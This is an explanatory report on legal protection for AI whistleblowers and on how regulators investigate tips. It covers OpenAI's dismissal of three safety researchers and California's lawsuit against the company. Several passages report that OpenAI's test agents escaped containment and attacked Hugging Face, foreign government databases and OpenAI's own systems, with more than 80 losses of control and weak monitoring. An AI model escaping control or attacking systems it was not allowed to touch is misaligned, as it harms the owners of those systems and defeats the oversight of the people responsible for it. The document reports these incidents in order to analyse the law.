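Later press reports say OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, had disappearing messages turned on (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The chats were on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the company suspected leaks of model designs. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

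The disappearing messages alone support neither account. Many people use the setting as an ordinary precaution, but it could also help hide a leak. It may have deleted the best evidence of what the researchers shared.

### Applying the law to the dismissals

The three would first have to show that California employment law applied to them, which depends largely on where they worked. They would then have to show that section 1107.1 or section 1102.5 protected something they disclosed.

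Korbak and Balesni have a good argument that they were covered employees. They had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked another company, work that closely fits the definition's "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Cal OES's view that the attack fell below the reporting threshold does not affect this argument, because the definition refers to responsibility for the risk. Whether Wang was covered depends more on what she managed for the safety team. A signed notice of rights from OpenAI would help any of them.

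It is much harder to say whether they disclosed a protected matter, because the information they shared is not public. Evidence that OpenAI could no longer monitor a model properly might qualify if it showed that the company had broken a promise in its safety framework, or that there was a specific danger of the model escaping control. A general worry that newer models are harder to monitor probably would not. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. That information would not be protected unless it also revealed a breach or a danger.

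The biggest obstacle is that METR and Redwood Research are not public authorities, and their staff are not managers or employees of OpenAI. Neither section protects a disclosure to them, even if OpenAI invited them in and everything the researchers told them was true. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, made the same point in a post quoted by Nolan, and added that the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures. He had no firm view on the dismissals because he didn't know what the researchers had shared.

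That policy question has reasonable arguments on both sides. A private group has no public duty to investigate, and a company needs some control over who sees the design of its models. But an employee whose job is to answer an evaluator's questions may answer less frankly if one misjudged reply could end their career. A developer could reduce that risk by agreeing in writing on what its staff may share.

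If OpenAI had authorised all the conversations, that would weaken its explanation for the dismissals but would not by itself make them illegal. Most employees in California work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for no reason or for any reason the law does not forbid, even a bad one.

The three would therefore have a better case if they had also raised their concerns inside OpenAI. Koch reports that Balesni described working with senior executives and the board on an agreement between AI companies to keep models' reasoning comprehensible. Any evidence of a breach or a catastrophic danger that he gave those executives could be a protected disclosure. Section 1102.5 applies even if making such disclosures is part of the employee's job, which would help both him and Korbak. But arguing for a better policy is not the same as disclosing a breach, and the public accounts do not show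 which he did.

Section 1102.5 would apply if OpenAI had dismissed the researchers because it believed they might give the state evidence of a breach. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that it did, though the Attorney General subpoenaed the company about cybersecurity incidents in the same week as the dismissals.

If any of them proved that a protected disclosure contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed that person anyway. Its investigation file would then matter more than its public statements. For Wang, a court would look at how the company had treated other people who opened an email they should not have seen. For Korbak and Balesni, it would need to see the rules on talking to evaluators and examples of what the two had shared. The letter of 8 October could not be the protected disclosure, because they published it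 after losing their jobs.

A separate warning at OpenAI fits the law much better. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to a letter from members of Congress that cites *The New York Times*. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If those executives had authority over the two employees or could fix the problem, they were among the people the law lists as recipients of protected reports. The employees would still have needed reasonable cause to believe that the poor monitoring broke a law or, if they were covered employees, created a catastrophic danger.

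That letter is also the main official response to the dismissals so far. Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent it to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. They called those dismissed "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and they asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. Constantin reports that the letter contained 11 sets of questions and set a deadline of 13 November.

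None of the three appears to have sued OpenAI. They have until about the start of October 2027 to complain to the Labor Commissioner, and generally longer to sue.

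## Other authorities that take reports, and the laws proposed

California's law does not protect contractors, and it protects few employees who report a danger when no law has been broken. It may not cover people who work in New York or London at all. Some of the workers it doesn't protect can report to another authority, depending on where they work, whether the company has misled investors, and whether it has government contracts.

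### What "federal authority" may mean

Congress has usually protected whistleblowers one sector at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists several examples, starting with nuclear energy in 1978. AI has no such law, and no federal agency has a general power to make a developer test a model or delay its release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking frontier developers to let the government review their models up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". The review is voluntary, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

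This makes one phrase in SB 53 hard to interpret. The Act protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger to "a federal authority", which could mean any federal agency or only one with power over the danger. Under the narrow reading, the phrase would cover almost no agency, because none clearly has that power. A court would more likely accept a report to an agency whose work relates to the danger, such as the FBI for a planned attack. A covered employee can avoid the question by sending the same report to California's Attorney General.

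### The Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) takes tips about possible breaches of securities law. Skipping a safety test does not in itself breach that law, but it becomes a matter for the SEC if the company misled investors about the test and a reasonable investor would have thought it important. The ban on fraud also covers private companies that sell shares.

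Suppose the engineer in San Francisco finds a presentation telling investors that every model passes a cyberattack test before release. That presentation and a description of the missing test would make a reasonable tip. The company would probably answer that one missing test did not affect the value of its shares. The engineer's case would be stronger with evidence that the test could have delayed a major release, or that a large customer had insisted on it.

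The SEC can punish the false statement, but it cannot order the company to run the test or withdraw the model. Someone who mainly wants the model fixed should also report to another authority.

People who have never worked for the company, including researchers, can also send tips to the SEC. The reward is a share of any large penalty, and people who want to qualify for it while staying anonymous must file through a lawyer. The lawyer checks who they are and keeps a signed copy of the form, and the SEC does not need their name until it pays the reward.

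The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created the programme, lets employees sue over retaliation and recover double their lost pay. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), however, the Supreme Court held that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells a manager about the false presentation and is fired before writing to the SEC has no claim under Dodd-Frank, even if they had planned to write.

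SEC Rule 21F-17 bans companies from impeding people who want to contact the SEC about a possible breach. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the SEC can use this rule to penalise a company for imposing a silencing agreement, even if nobody was silenced.

In July 2024 anonymous whistleblowers used the rule against OpenAI, complaining to the SEC that the company's agreements made staff waive their right to whistleblower rewards and get consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork. *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* describes such agreements as illegal, but its publisher, KKC, is not neutral because it is a law firm that represented anonymous AI whistleblowers. The SEC does not appear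 to have announced any action over the complaint.

### What changed for Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's staff came under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 when the company listed its shares in November 2026. The Act may protect employees of listed companies with AI products if they disclose securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of any SEC rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

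Unlike Dodd-Frank, Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who tell only a manager. It also covers reports to federal agencies and members of Congress, and employers cannot use an arbitration clause to keep a claim out of court. But an employee has only 180 days from the retaliation to complain to the US Labor Department.

Anthropic must also now publish annual and quarterly reports, which gives staff more official statements to check against what they know. If a report says the company followed its safety framework, an employee who knows it did not may have a securities matter to report to the SEC. But an employee who thinks the company has honestly described a dangerous plan still has no securities matter to report.

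The listing may also help some outside testers. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Supreme Court extended Sarbanes-Oxley to employees of a listed company's contractors in *Lawson v. FMR*. Courts have since disagreed about which contractors' employees the ruling covers.

### Developers with federal contracts

Employees of federal contractors already have some protection when they report a danger, even if no law has been broken. Section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code bans contractors from punishing employees who report evidence of, among other things, "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Section 4701 of title 10 gives similar protection to defence contractors' employees. Both sections cover reports to an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), a member of Congress or a company manager responsible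 for investigating, but not to the press.

Sayidali and colleagues say that AI safety warnings generally fall outside federal protection for private-sector workers. That seems too pessimistic where the developer sells its models to the government, as several do. But the Pentagon has bought some AI work through "other transactions", which are not ordinary procurement contracts, and a company could argue that the protections for contractors' employees don't cover these agreements. An employee may want to ask a lawyer what kind of agreement the company has.

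The Senate passed a bill on 21 May 2026 that would widen the defence law by replacing "an employee" with "a protected individual", according to congress.wiki's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026). The House of Representatives would also have to pass it.

### New York and Illinois

An engineer who reports dangerous but legal conduct is better protected in New York than most of their colleagues are in California. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects people who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It covers individual contractors and employees in any job. It does not require a risk of mass casualties, and LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough.

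Suppose a contractor in New York finds that a model gives dangerous medical advice to suicidal users, and the company plans to release it anyway. SB 53 would not protect the contractor, but section 740 could cover a report to a public body, which includes regulators, police and legislators.

However, the contractor must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor first and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. The exceptions include an imminent and serious danger to the public and a reasonable fear that the company will destroy evidence. Someone who wants to stay anonymous should get advice before filing, because telling a supervisor may reveal who they are.

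New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, appears to add no whistleblower protection, but its new duties on developers give staff more breaches to report under section 740. The amended Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. These duties begin on 1 January 2027. Until then, a New York employee who learns of an unreported incident has to rely on the danger the incident poses or on another law.

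*Trust but Verify* reports that SB 53 has inspired a similar framework in Illinois. Employees there can also use the state's general Whistleblower Act, which since January 2025 has covered good-faith reports of breaches of state or federal law and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues therefore overstate when they call New York the only state that protects reports of anything other than illegality. However, Illinois does not protect genuinely independent contractors.

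### The United Kingdom

British law protects workers who report dangers, even lawful ones, though it has no separate category for AI whistleblowers. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker can report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety if they reasonably believe that the danger is likely and that reporting it is in the public interest. The law covers employees, agency workers and some contractors. It voids any agreement that would stop them from making a protected report, and sets no upper limit on compensation if they are dismissed for making one.

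Finding the right authority is harder. Workers are best protected when they report to their employer or to an officially listed body that is responsible for the matter. The list includes the Information Commissioner for data protection and Ofcom for online safety, but no listed regulator supervises frontier AI as such. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but it is not a regulator and does not appear to be on the list.

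The engineer in London who reports a skipped test to the EU AI Office would therefore have to meet the stricter conditions for wider disclosures. They must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must have acted reasonably overall. They must normally also have raised the matter already, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up if they tell their employer. A sensible first step would be to report the skipped test to the employer in writing and keep a copy.

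The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee addressed whistleblowers in its November 2026 report, *Guardrails for growth*. Committee recommendations do not change the law. The government normally has two months to reply, so it may not do so until January 2027.

### The federal bills in December 2026

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, in May 2025. LawAI counts three Republican and three Democratic colleagues who joined him, while the bill lists five co-sponsors. It went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* shows no later action as of June 2026. In one week, 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

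In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) lists an amendment from the two senators on 24 June that "was ordered to lie on the table", meaning they had filed it but the Senate had not yet considered it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that by October the House and Senate were reconciling their versions of the bill. The amendment does not appear to have become law.

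The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its supporters have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

The table compares S. 1792 with the main laws that US employees can already use outside California.

| Law | Who is protected | What they can report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act | Employees who have reported to the SEC | Possible breaches of securities law | SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay |
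| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and of some of their contractors | Fraud against shareholders, breaches of SEC rules | Manager, federal agency or Congress | Reinstatement, back pay, other losses |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees and individual contractors | Breaches of law, substantial and specific dangers | Supervisor or public body | Reinstatement, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages |
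| S. 1792 (not yet law) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, weak security around advanced AI | Regulator, law enforcement, Congress, or a manager or colleague with authority to act | Reinstatement, double back pay, other losses |

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) already covers contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the defence amendment with adding them. The Act also covers any security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI. A security engineer could therefore report poorly protected model weights before they were stolen, without having to predict how many people the theft might harm.

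Under the bill, a dismissed employee would first complain to the Labor Department and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The bill adopts the complaint procedure from aviation law, which normally gives employees only 90 days to file. Unless Congress changes this, an employee who waits six months could lose the claim. The time limit of six years or more that Gitau and colleagues describe applies only to the lawsuit.

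### "Substantial and specific danger"

The standard comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers federal government employees. A federal appeals court explained how to apply it in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a case about a police chief who had warned that staff shortages endangered the public. Courts consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how serious it would be. They do not protect warnings about harm that would occur only in speculative or improbable conditions.

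A researcher could probably meet this standard by showing that a model due for release next month gives reliable instructions for making a pathogen, whether the likely death toll was 30 or 300. The standard is much easier to meet than SB 53's requirement of a catastrophic risk, as Sayidali and colleagues argue. But a researcher who reports that AI might cause human extinction in the 2030s could fail to meet it, because the danger is far off and hard to specify. A researcher's report should describe what a particular model can do and when people will be able to use it.

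Under S. 1792, unlike the 1989 Act, a danger is reportable only if there has been a "failure to appropriately respond" to it. Gitau and colleagues object that nobody has defined an appropriate response, and that a company could cite almost any measure, even a cosmetic one, as proof that it responded.

They overstate the problem when they say the employee would have to establish that the company's response was inadequate, because the bill protects an employee who reasonably believes it was. But the condition could still leave people who report early unprotected. If a tester finds a dangerous capability and calls a regulator an hour later, the company has not had time to respond, so its response is not obviously inadequate. Removing the condition would solve this, and the bill would still require the danger to be substantial and specific.

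### What the bills leave out

S. 1792 would make a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against someone who reports, but it would not punish the company for writing it. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that broad agreements deter people from reporting even when courts would not enforce them. They want Congress to copy the SEC's rule and make it illegal to impose such an agreement. This would help employees who never report because of what their contract says, and who therefore have no retaliation to sue over.

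The bill also covers only people who are paid by the company. A university researcher who accepts a developer's invitation to attack its model for free would have no protection if the developer closed the researcher's account after an unwelcome finding. The bill would not clearly protect an employee of an evaluation group who reports on the developer that gave the group access. Gitau and colleagues would extend it to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Developers would still need to be able to cut off testers who break security rules, so a court would have to decide whether a developer ended access for that reason or because of what the tester found or reported.

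The remaining gap that Sayidali and colleagues identify concerns shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put engineers' median pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. The bill would probably let employees recover shares they had already earned before the company cancelled them. It is less clear whether "back pay" includes shares they would have earned later. Anthropic's listing has made its shares easier to value, but at a private company a court may find the loss too speculative. Staff at private companies also often can't cash in their shares until the company arranges a sale.

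Gitau and colleagues also want Congress to copy California's 90-day presumption of retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a case where this might matter. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The presumption would apply only if her objections qualified for protection. It would then make the company produce its evidence first, but would not decide who is right.

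Many AI workers have another reason to stay silent, because their visas depend on their employer. The bill does not expressly mention immigration status, and double back pay would be little help to someone who had to leave the country before winning it. Gitau and colleagues propose giving such workers permission to work while their complaints are pending.

The usual objection to broader protection is that it puts trade secrets at risk. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* accepts that employers have a legitimate interest in secrecy but argues that S. 1792 respects it. The list of recipients supports this, since the bill does not protect anyone who gives the secret to a newspaper or a rival. Gitau and colleagues would also allow public disclosure when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent, as EU law does. This would help when an agency ignores a serious warning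 but would also make the trade-secret objection much stronger.

### The Great American AI Act and state law

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a much broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. DLA Piper's *US Federal* reports that it combines whistleblower protections with mandatory outside audits, civil penalties and limits on some state AI laws. Sayidali and colleagues regard its whistleblower provisions as a step forward but consider S. 1792 stronger.

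Industry, civil society and labour groups soon opposed the draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). On 23 July its sponsors introduced one part separately as the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models and pressed for a committee session on the bill in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

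Federal limits on state laws could matter as much to whistleblowers as the new protections. S. 1792 covers breaches of federal law but not of state law, so it would not protect a contractor who reported only that a developer had broken SB 53, for example by skipping a required test. If Congress replaced SB 53's duties with equivalent federal ones, the contractor could report the skipped test as a breach of federal law. If Congress blocked the state's duties without replacing them, even employees in California could no longer report a breach of those duties, which is now their safest ground for a report.

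## How a supervisor checks a tip and acts on it

An official who receives a tip usually has to find proof elsewhere, without exposing the person who sent it. The AI Office and California's authorities have published little about how they do this. Older agencies have faced the same problems for decades, so their practice is the best guide to most of the steps.

### Logging and sorting reports

The authority first records the report and confirms to the reporter that it has arrived. Under the Whistleblower Directive, national authorities must keep a record of every report, but only for as long as they need it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises banks and other financial firms, has a separate whistleblowing team. The team talks to the reporter and passes the information to the supervisors who deal with the firm. It normally leaves out the reporter's name, so those supervisors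 can't accidentally reveal it in a meeting with the firm.

The authority then has to decide whether it has power over the matter and how quickly it must act. EU countries may let their authorities close reports of clearly minor breaches, and handle reports of serious breaches first when they receive too many. With AI developers, timing often matters as much as the seriousness of the breach. A skipped test is more urgent if the model comes out on Friday than if the company withdrew it last year. Evidence can also disappear, for instance if the company's chat system deletes messages after 30 days.

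Suppose an official had read in late May 2026 that OpenAI's test agents were reaching the internet. The most useful question would have been whether they still could. If so, the official would have had good reason to phone the company that day, but if staff had already cut off their access, the report could have waited a week.

The official must understand the technology well enough to ask that question. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that California's Attorney General planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Mätzler notes that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

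### Separating knowledge from hearsay

The Dublin engineer makes four claims in the tip: that the company promised a cyberattack evaluation in its safety framework, that it released the model on 9 October, that nobody ran the evaluation, and that two internal records should show this. An official can check the first two against public documents in a few minutes. If either is wrong, the official should ask about it before going further.

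The third claim is the important one, and it is hard for one person to know. The engineer may have been in the room when a manager dropped the test, or may have heard about it at lunch. Even a member of the evaluation team might not know that an outside contractor had run it. The official could therefore send these questions through the inbox:

- How do you know that nobody ran the test, and when did you find out?
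- Who else could have run it, inside or outside the company?
- When did you last see the tracker entry, and what did it say?
- Which of these details could identify you?

The SEC similarly asks whistleblowers on its tip form how and from whom they got their information, and which documents could reveal their identity.

Hearsay still has some use. If the engineer writes that a colleague on the evaluation team described the decision, the official knows there is a witness. But approaching the colleague could expose the engineer, so it is usually better to use the hearsay to decide which records to request.

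Before asking the company for anything, the official can check the tip against records the authorities already hold. In California, the Attorney General's staff could ask Cal OES for the developer's risk summaries and incident reports. A company that has signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice gives the AI Office a report on each new model. If that report describes the evaluations but leaves out the cyberattack test, the official has a second piece of evidence at no risk to the engineer.

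A second tip also helps if the two people learned of the problem separately, but two engineers who heard the same rumour from the same colleague count as one source.

### From a tip to a precise demand

A tip is seldom proof by itself, and is most useful for helping the official decide what to ask for. The sender may have misunderstood what they saw or have a grudge, and the company cannot question a sender whose name it does not know.

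Without a tip, an official might ask a developer for all its "safety documents". The company's lawyers could object that the request is too broad. They could also send the published framework and 400 pages of results from the tests the company ran, which would not reveal that it had skipped one.

With the engineer's tip, the official can ask for the start date, end date and results of every cyberattack evaluation of the model released on 9 October, and for the tracker entries from the six weeks before release. The company then has to produce the records, admit that it has none, or lie to the official.

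A precise demand is also easier to enforce. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court held that a state agency's investigative subpoena must fall within the agency's authority, seek reasonably relevant information and not be too indefinite. Article 91 of the AI Act requires the Commission to state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information it wants and set a deadline.

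### Hiding the source behind a wider request

The more precise a supervisor's request to a developer, the more it can reveal about who prompted it. Sharing a source's documents with the company can also identify the source. In 1973 Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the European Commission papers about the company's anti-competitive conduct and asked it to keep his name secret. Commission officials later gave the company copies of some of the papers, and it used them to identify him. Swiss police arrested Adams at the end of 1974, and a Swiss court convicted him of economic espionage.

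In 1985 the EU's Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay half of Adams's damages because it had failed to warn him when it learned that the company might have him prosecuted. The court held Adams responsible for the other half, partly because he had not told the Commission that the papers could identify him.

Supervisors usually handle this by requesting a wider set of documents, so that the important one is among many. The table shows how this would work for the Dublin engineer.

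| What the official asks for | What the company can infer | Cost to the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the cyberattack evaluation of one model | Someone who knew about the missing test has talked | None |
| Records of every evaluation of that model | The authority is interested in the model | More to read, and a later answer |
| Evaluation records for all recent models, from every large developer | Very little | Probably months of extra work |

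The second request is often the best compromise, but it may not be enough if the company knows exactly which test it skipped. The San Francisco engineer's employer received a request for its evaluation records in April and dismissed the engineer in May, although the request did not single out the cyberattack test.

The official can also try to get the same document another way. If the company has published a summary of its evaluations, the official can ask for the records behind each result as an ordinary follow-up. In California, the state can subpoena an outside evaluator, or the cloud company whose logs would show whether the test ran. The AI Office has fewer options, because Article 91 requests go to the model's provider.

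The official should tell the reporter which route they have chosen before acting on it. The reporter may notice that a harmless-looking phrase appears in only one internal document, or may want to see a lawyer before the request arrives. When a dangerous release is days away, there may be no time for a wide request, and the official has to ask whether the reporter accepts the risk of a precise one.

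Officials also have to be careful about what they say in public. If an agency denied having a source whenever it had none, its silence in other cases would reveal that it had one. California's Department of Justice told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation of an alleged breach of SB 53. That practice protects whistleblowers, but it can also frustrate those who want to know whether anybody is acting on their report.

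### Trade secrets, legal advice and anonymous evidence

A company cannot normally refuse a supervisor's request just because a document contains trade secrets. The AI Act requires officials to keep those secrets confidential. California makes it a misdemeanour for an investigator to divulge confidential business information from subpoenaed papers, except in a report to the head of the department or in legal proceedings. A court can seal documents or limit who may read them. SB 53 lets developers redact only the documents they publish, and they must keep the unredacted information for five years, so the Attorney General can ask for it.

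Legal advice is more difficult. California protects a company's confidential communications with its lawyers, including in-house lawyers. In EU competition cases, the protection is narrower and does not cover in-house lawyers. The AI Office would probably follow the competition rule under the AI Act, but no court appears to have confirmed this.

A whistleblower who attaches a lawyer's memo to a tip can damage the case and reveal their identity. In *Rico v. Mitsubishi* (2007), the California Supreme Court held that a lawyer who accidentally receives an opponent's plainly privileged papers must stop reading them and notify the other side. California courts have applied similar rules to papers that an employee took. If a state lawyer had to notify the developer, the developer would learn of the leak. The SEC asks people to identify anything they got from a lawyer, and agencies can have someone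 outside the case team check such material before the team sees it.

An anonymous tip is generally inadmissible in a California court as proof that its claims are true, because it is hearsay. The company's own statements are usually admissible against it, as are many of its routine records, so the state tries to prove its case with those and without using the tip.

EU courts are more flexible. In *Salzgitter Mannesmann v Commission* (2007), a case about a steel-tube cartel, the Court of Justice allowed the Commission to rely on a document from an informant it would not name. Anonymity may make such a document less convincing, so the Commission still needs other evidence.

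The company may also ask the court to make the state name its source. Section 1041 of California's Evidence Code lets a public body refuse to identify someone who confidentially reported a violation of law, if the need for secrecy outweighs the need for disclosure. The section doesn't apply if a covered employee reported a danger that broke no law. The state would then have to rely on its broader privilege for official information, which usually requires a similar balancing test.

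### The skipped test in Brussels

The AI Office has already sent the kind of broad request that could hide the Dublin engineer's tip. On 24 August 2026, it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. According to Mätzler, it also asked providers whose models pose systemic risk about their duties under Article 55.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, says the Office had been very cooperative until then. It now expects providers to have checked whether their models pose systemic risk, drafted their documentation, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Nothing public links the August requests to a tip, and their timing and the number of recipients suggest a routine check.

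The Office calls these requests "simple", which is a legal term in EU competition law. There, a company may decline to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. The AI Act makes no such distinction, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request under Article 91.

Suppose the Office sends a second round of requests in November, asking each provider to list the evaluations in its framework, the date and results of each, and any decision to drop one. The engineer's employer might admit that nobody ran the cyberattack test. The Office would then have to decide whether the omission broke Article 55, and it could do so without mentioning a whistleblower.

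If the company pointed to a substitute test instead, the Office would need to judge whether that test was good enough. The engineer could help by explaining through the inbox, for example, that the company tested the model with exam questions about hacking, when it had promised in its framework to have the model attack a simulated network.

If the company claims to have run the promised test, the Office can ask for logs showing when the test started, which model version it used and who reviewed the results. A false answer could lead to a fine even if the Office never proves that the company skipped the test.

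When documents are not enough, Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model itself, including through access to its source code. The Office still needs the October records to prove the breach, because an evaluation would show what the model can do but not whether the company had checked this before releasing it.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the company will see the evidence against it, the engineer is safest if the decision relies entirely on the company's own records.

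### The skipped test in California

In California, the Attorney General would probably begin with a subpoena. It should cover the evaluation records and the version of the safety framework in force on the release date, because the company may have rewritten the framework since then.

To win a claim that the company violated its framework, the state would have to prove that the company is a large frontier developer, that the framework required the test, and that the company did not run it. The state would not have to prove that anyone was hurt. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million for each one.

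Disputes over whether a developer broke its safety framework will often be about the framework's wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework, and therefore SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model that OpenAI had placed in the framework's "high" category for cybersecurity risk. Fortune reports that OpenAI believed it had complied and said its safety report for the model clarified ambiguous language in the framework.

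The watchdog had to argue from published documents. An employee might have known how OpenAI's staff understood the disputed passage before the release. An email from months earlier showing how staff treated the safeguards would be more useful than further argument about grammar. It would be strong evidence for the state if they treated the safeguards as compulsory, and would help OpenAI if they treated them as optional.

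The San Francisco engineer's employer may also have made a false statement, for example by writing in the model's transparency report that it had completed every evaluation in its framework. The state would have to show that the statement was materially false or misleading. Since SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, the state should also use the subpoena to find out who approved the statement and what the evaluation team had told them. If the engineer knows that a manager warned the report's author on 6 October, the state can ask for that week's drafts and messages.

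### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's case against OpenAI shows how much harder this is without a list of the relevant records. Bonta already knew the company well. In 2025 he cleared its restructuring and signed a binding security agreement with it that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, quotes him as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start".

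California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September 2026 and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September. The subpoena sought more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta's department was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law, according to the Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

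According to the California Attorney General's complaint, the few dozen redacted messages OpenAI gave the state had all been sent to people outside the company and described some incidents only in general terms. The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, describes this as an accusation that OpenAI obstructed the investigation.

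Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. An employee who knew about one of the more than 50 undisclosed incidents could have given the state a date and the name of a system, which OpenAI would have found much harder to answer with a blog post.

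Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. He alleges that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint also describes attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases that held health information. In one incident, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself.

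The complaint's title page names two laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance provision in section 3494 of the Civil Code. It does not name SB 53, and press accounts of the lawsuit do not mention a separate claim under that law.

One allegation would nevertheless fit SB 53 well. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. If a court agreed, the failure might also count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets the state rely on breaches of other laws.

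The state has not explained why it chose the older laws, but they have some advantages over SB 53. A business practice can be deceptive under the Unfair Competition Law even if the company did not intend to mislead anyone, and a misleading statement doesn't have to concern catastrophic risk. The nuisance claim lets the state ask for changes to how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53 provides mainly for penalties.

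The complaint asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. It would take 400 violations to equal one maximum penalty under SB 53, but a case can involve many more. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, after the trial judge counted individual misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants as violations. The state also wants OpenAI to repay money and give up profits it obtained through the alleged violations.

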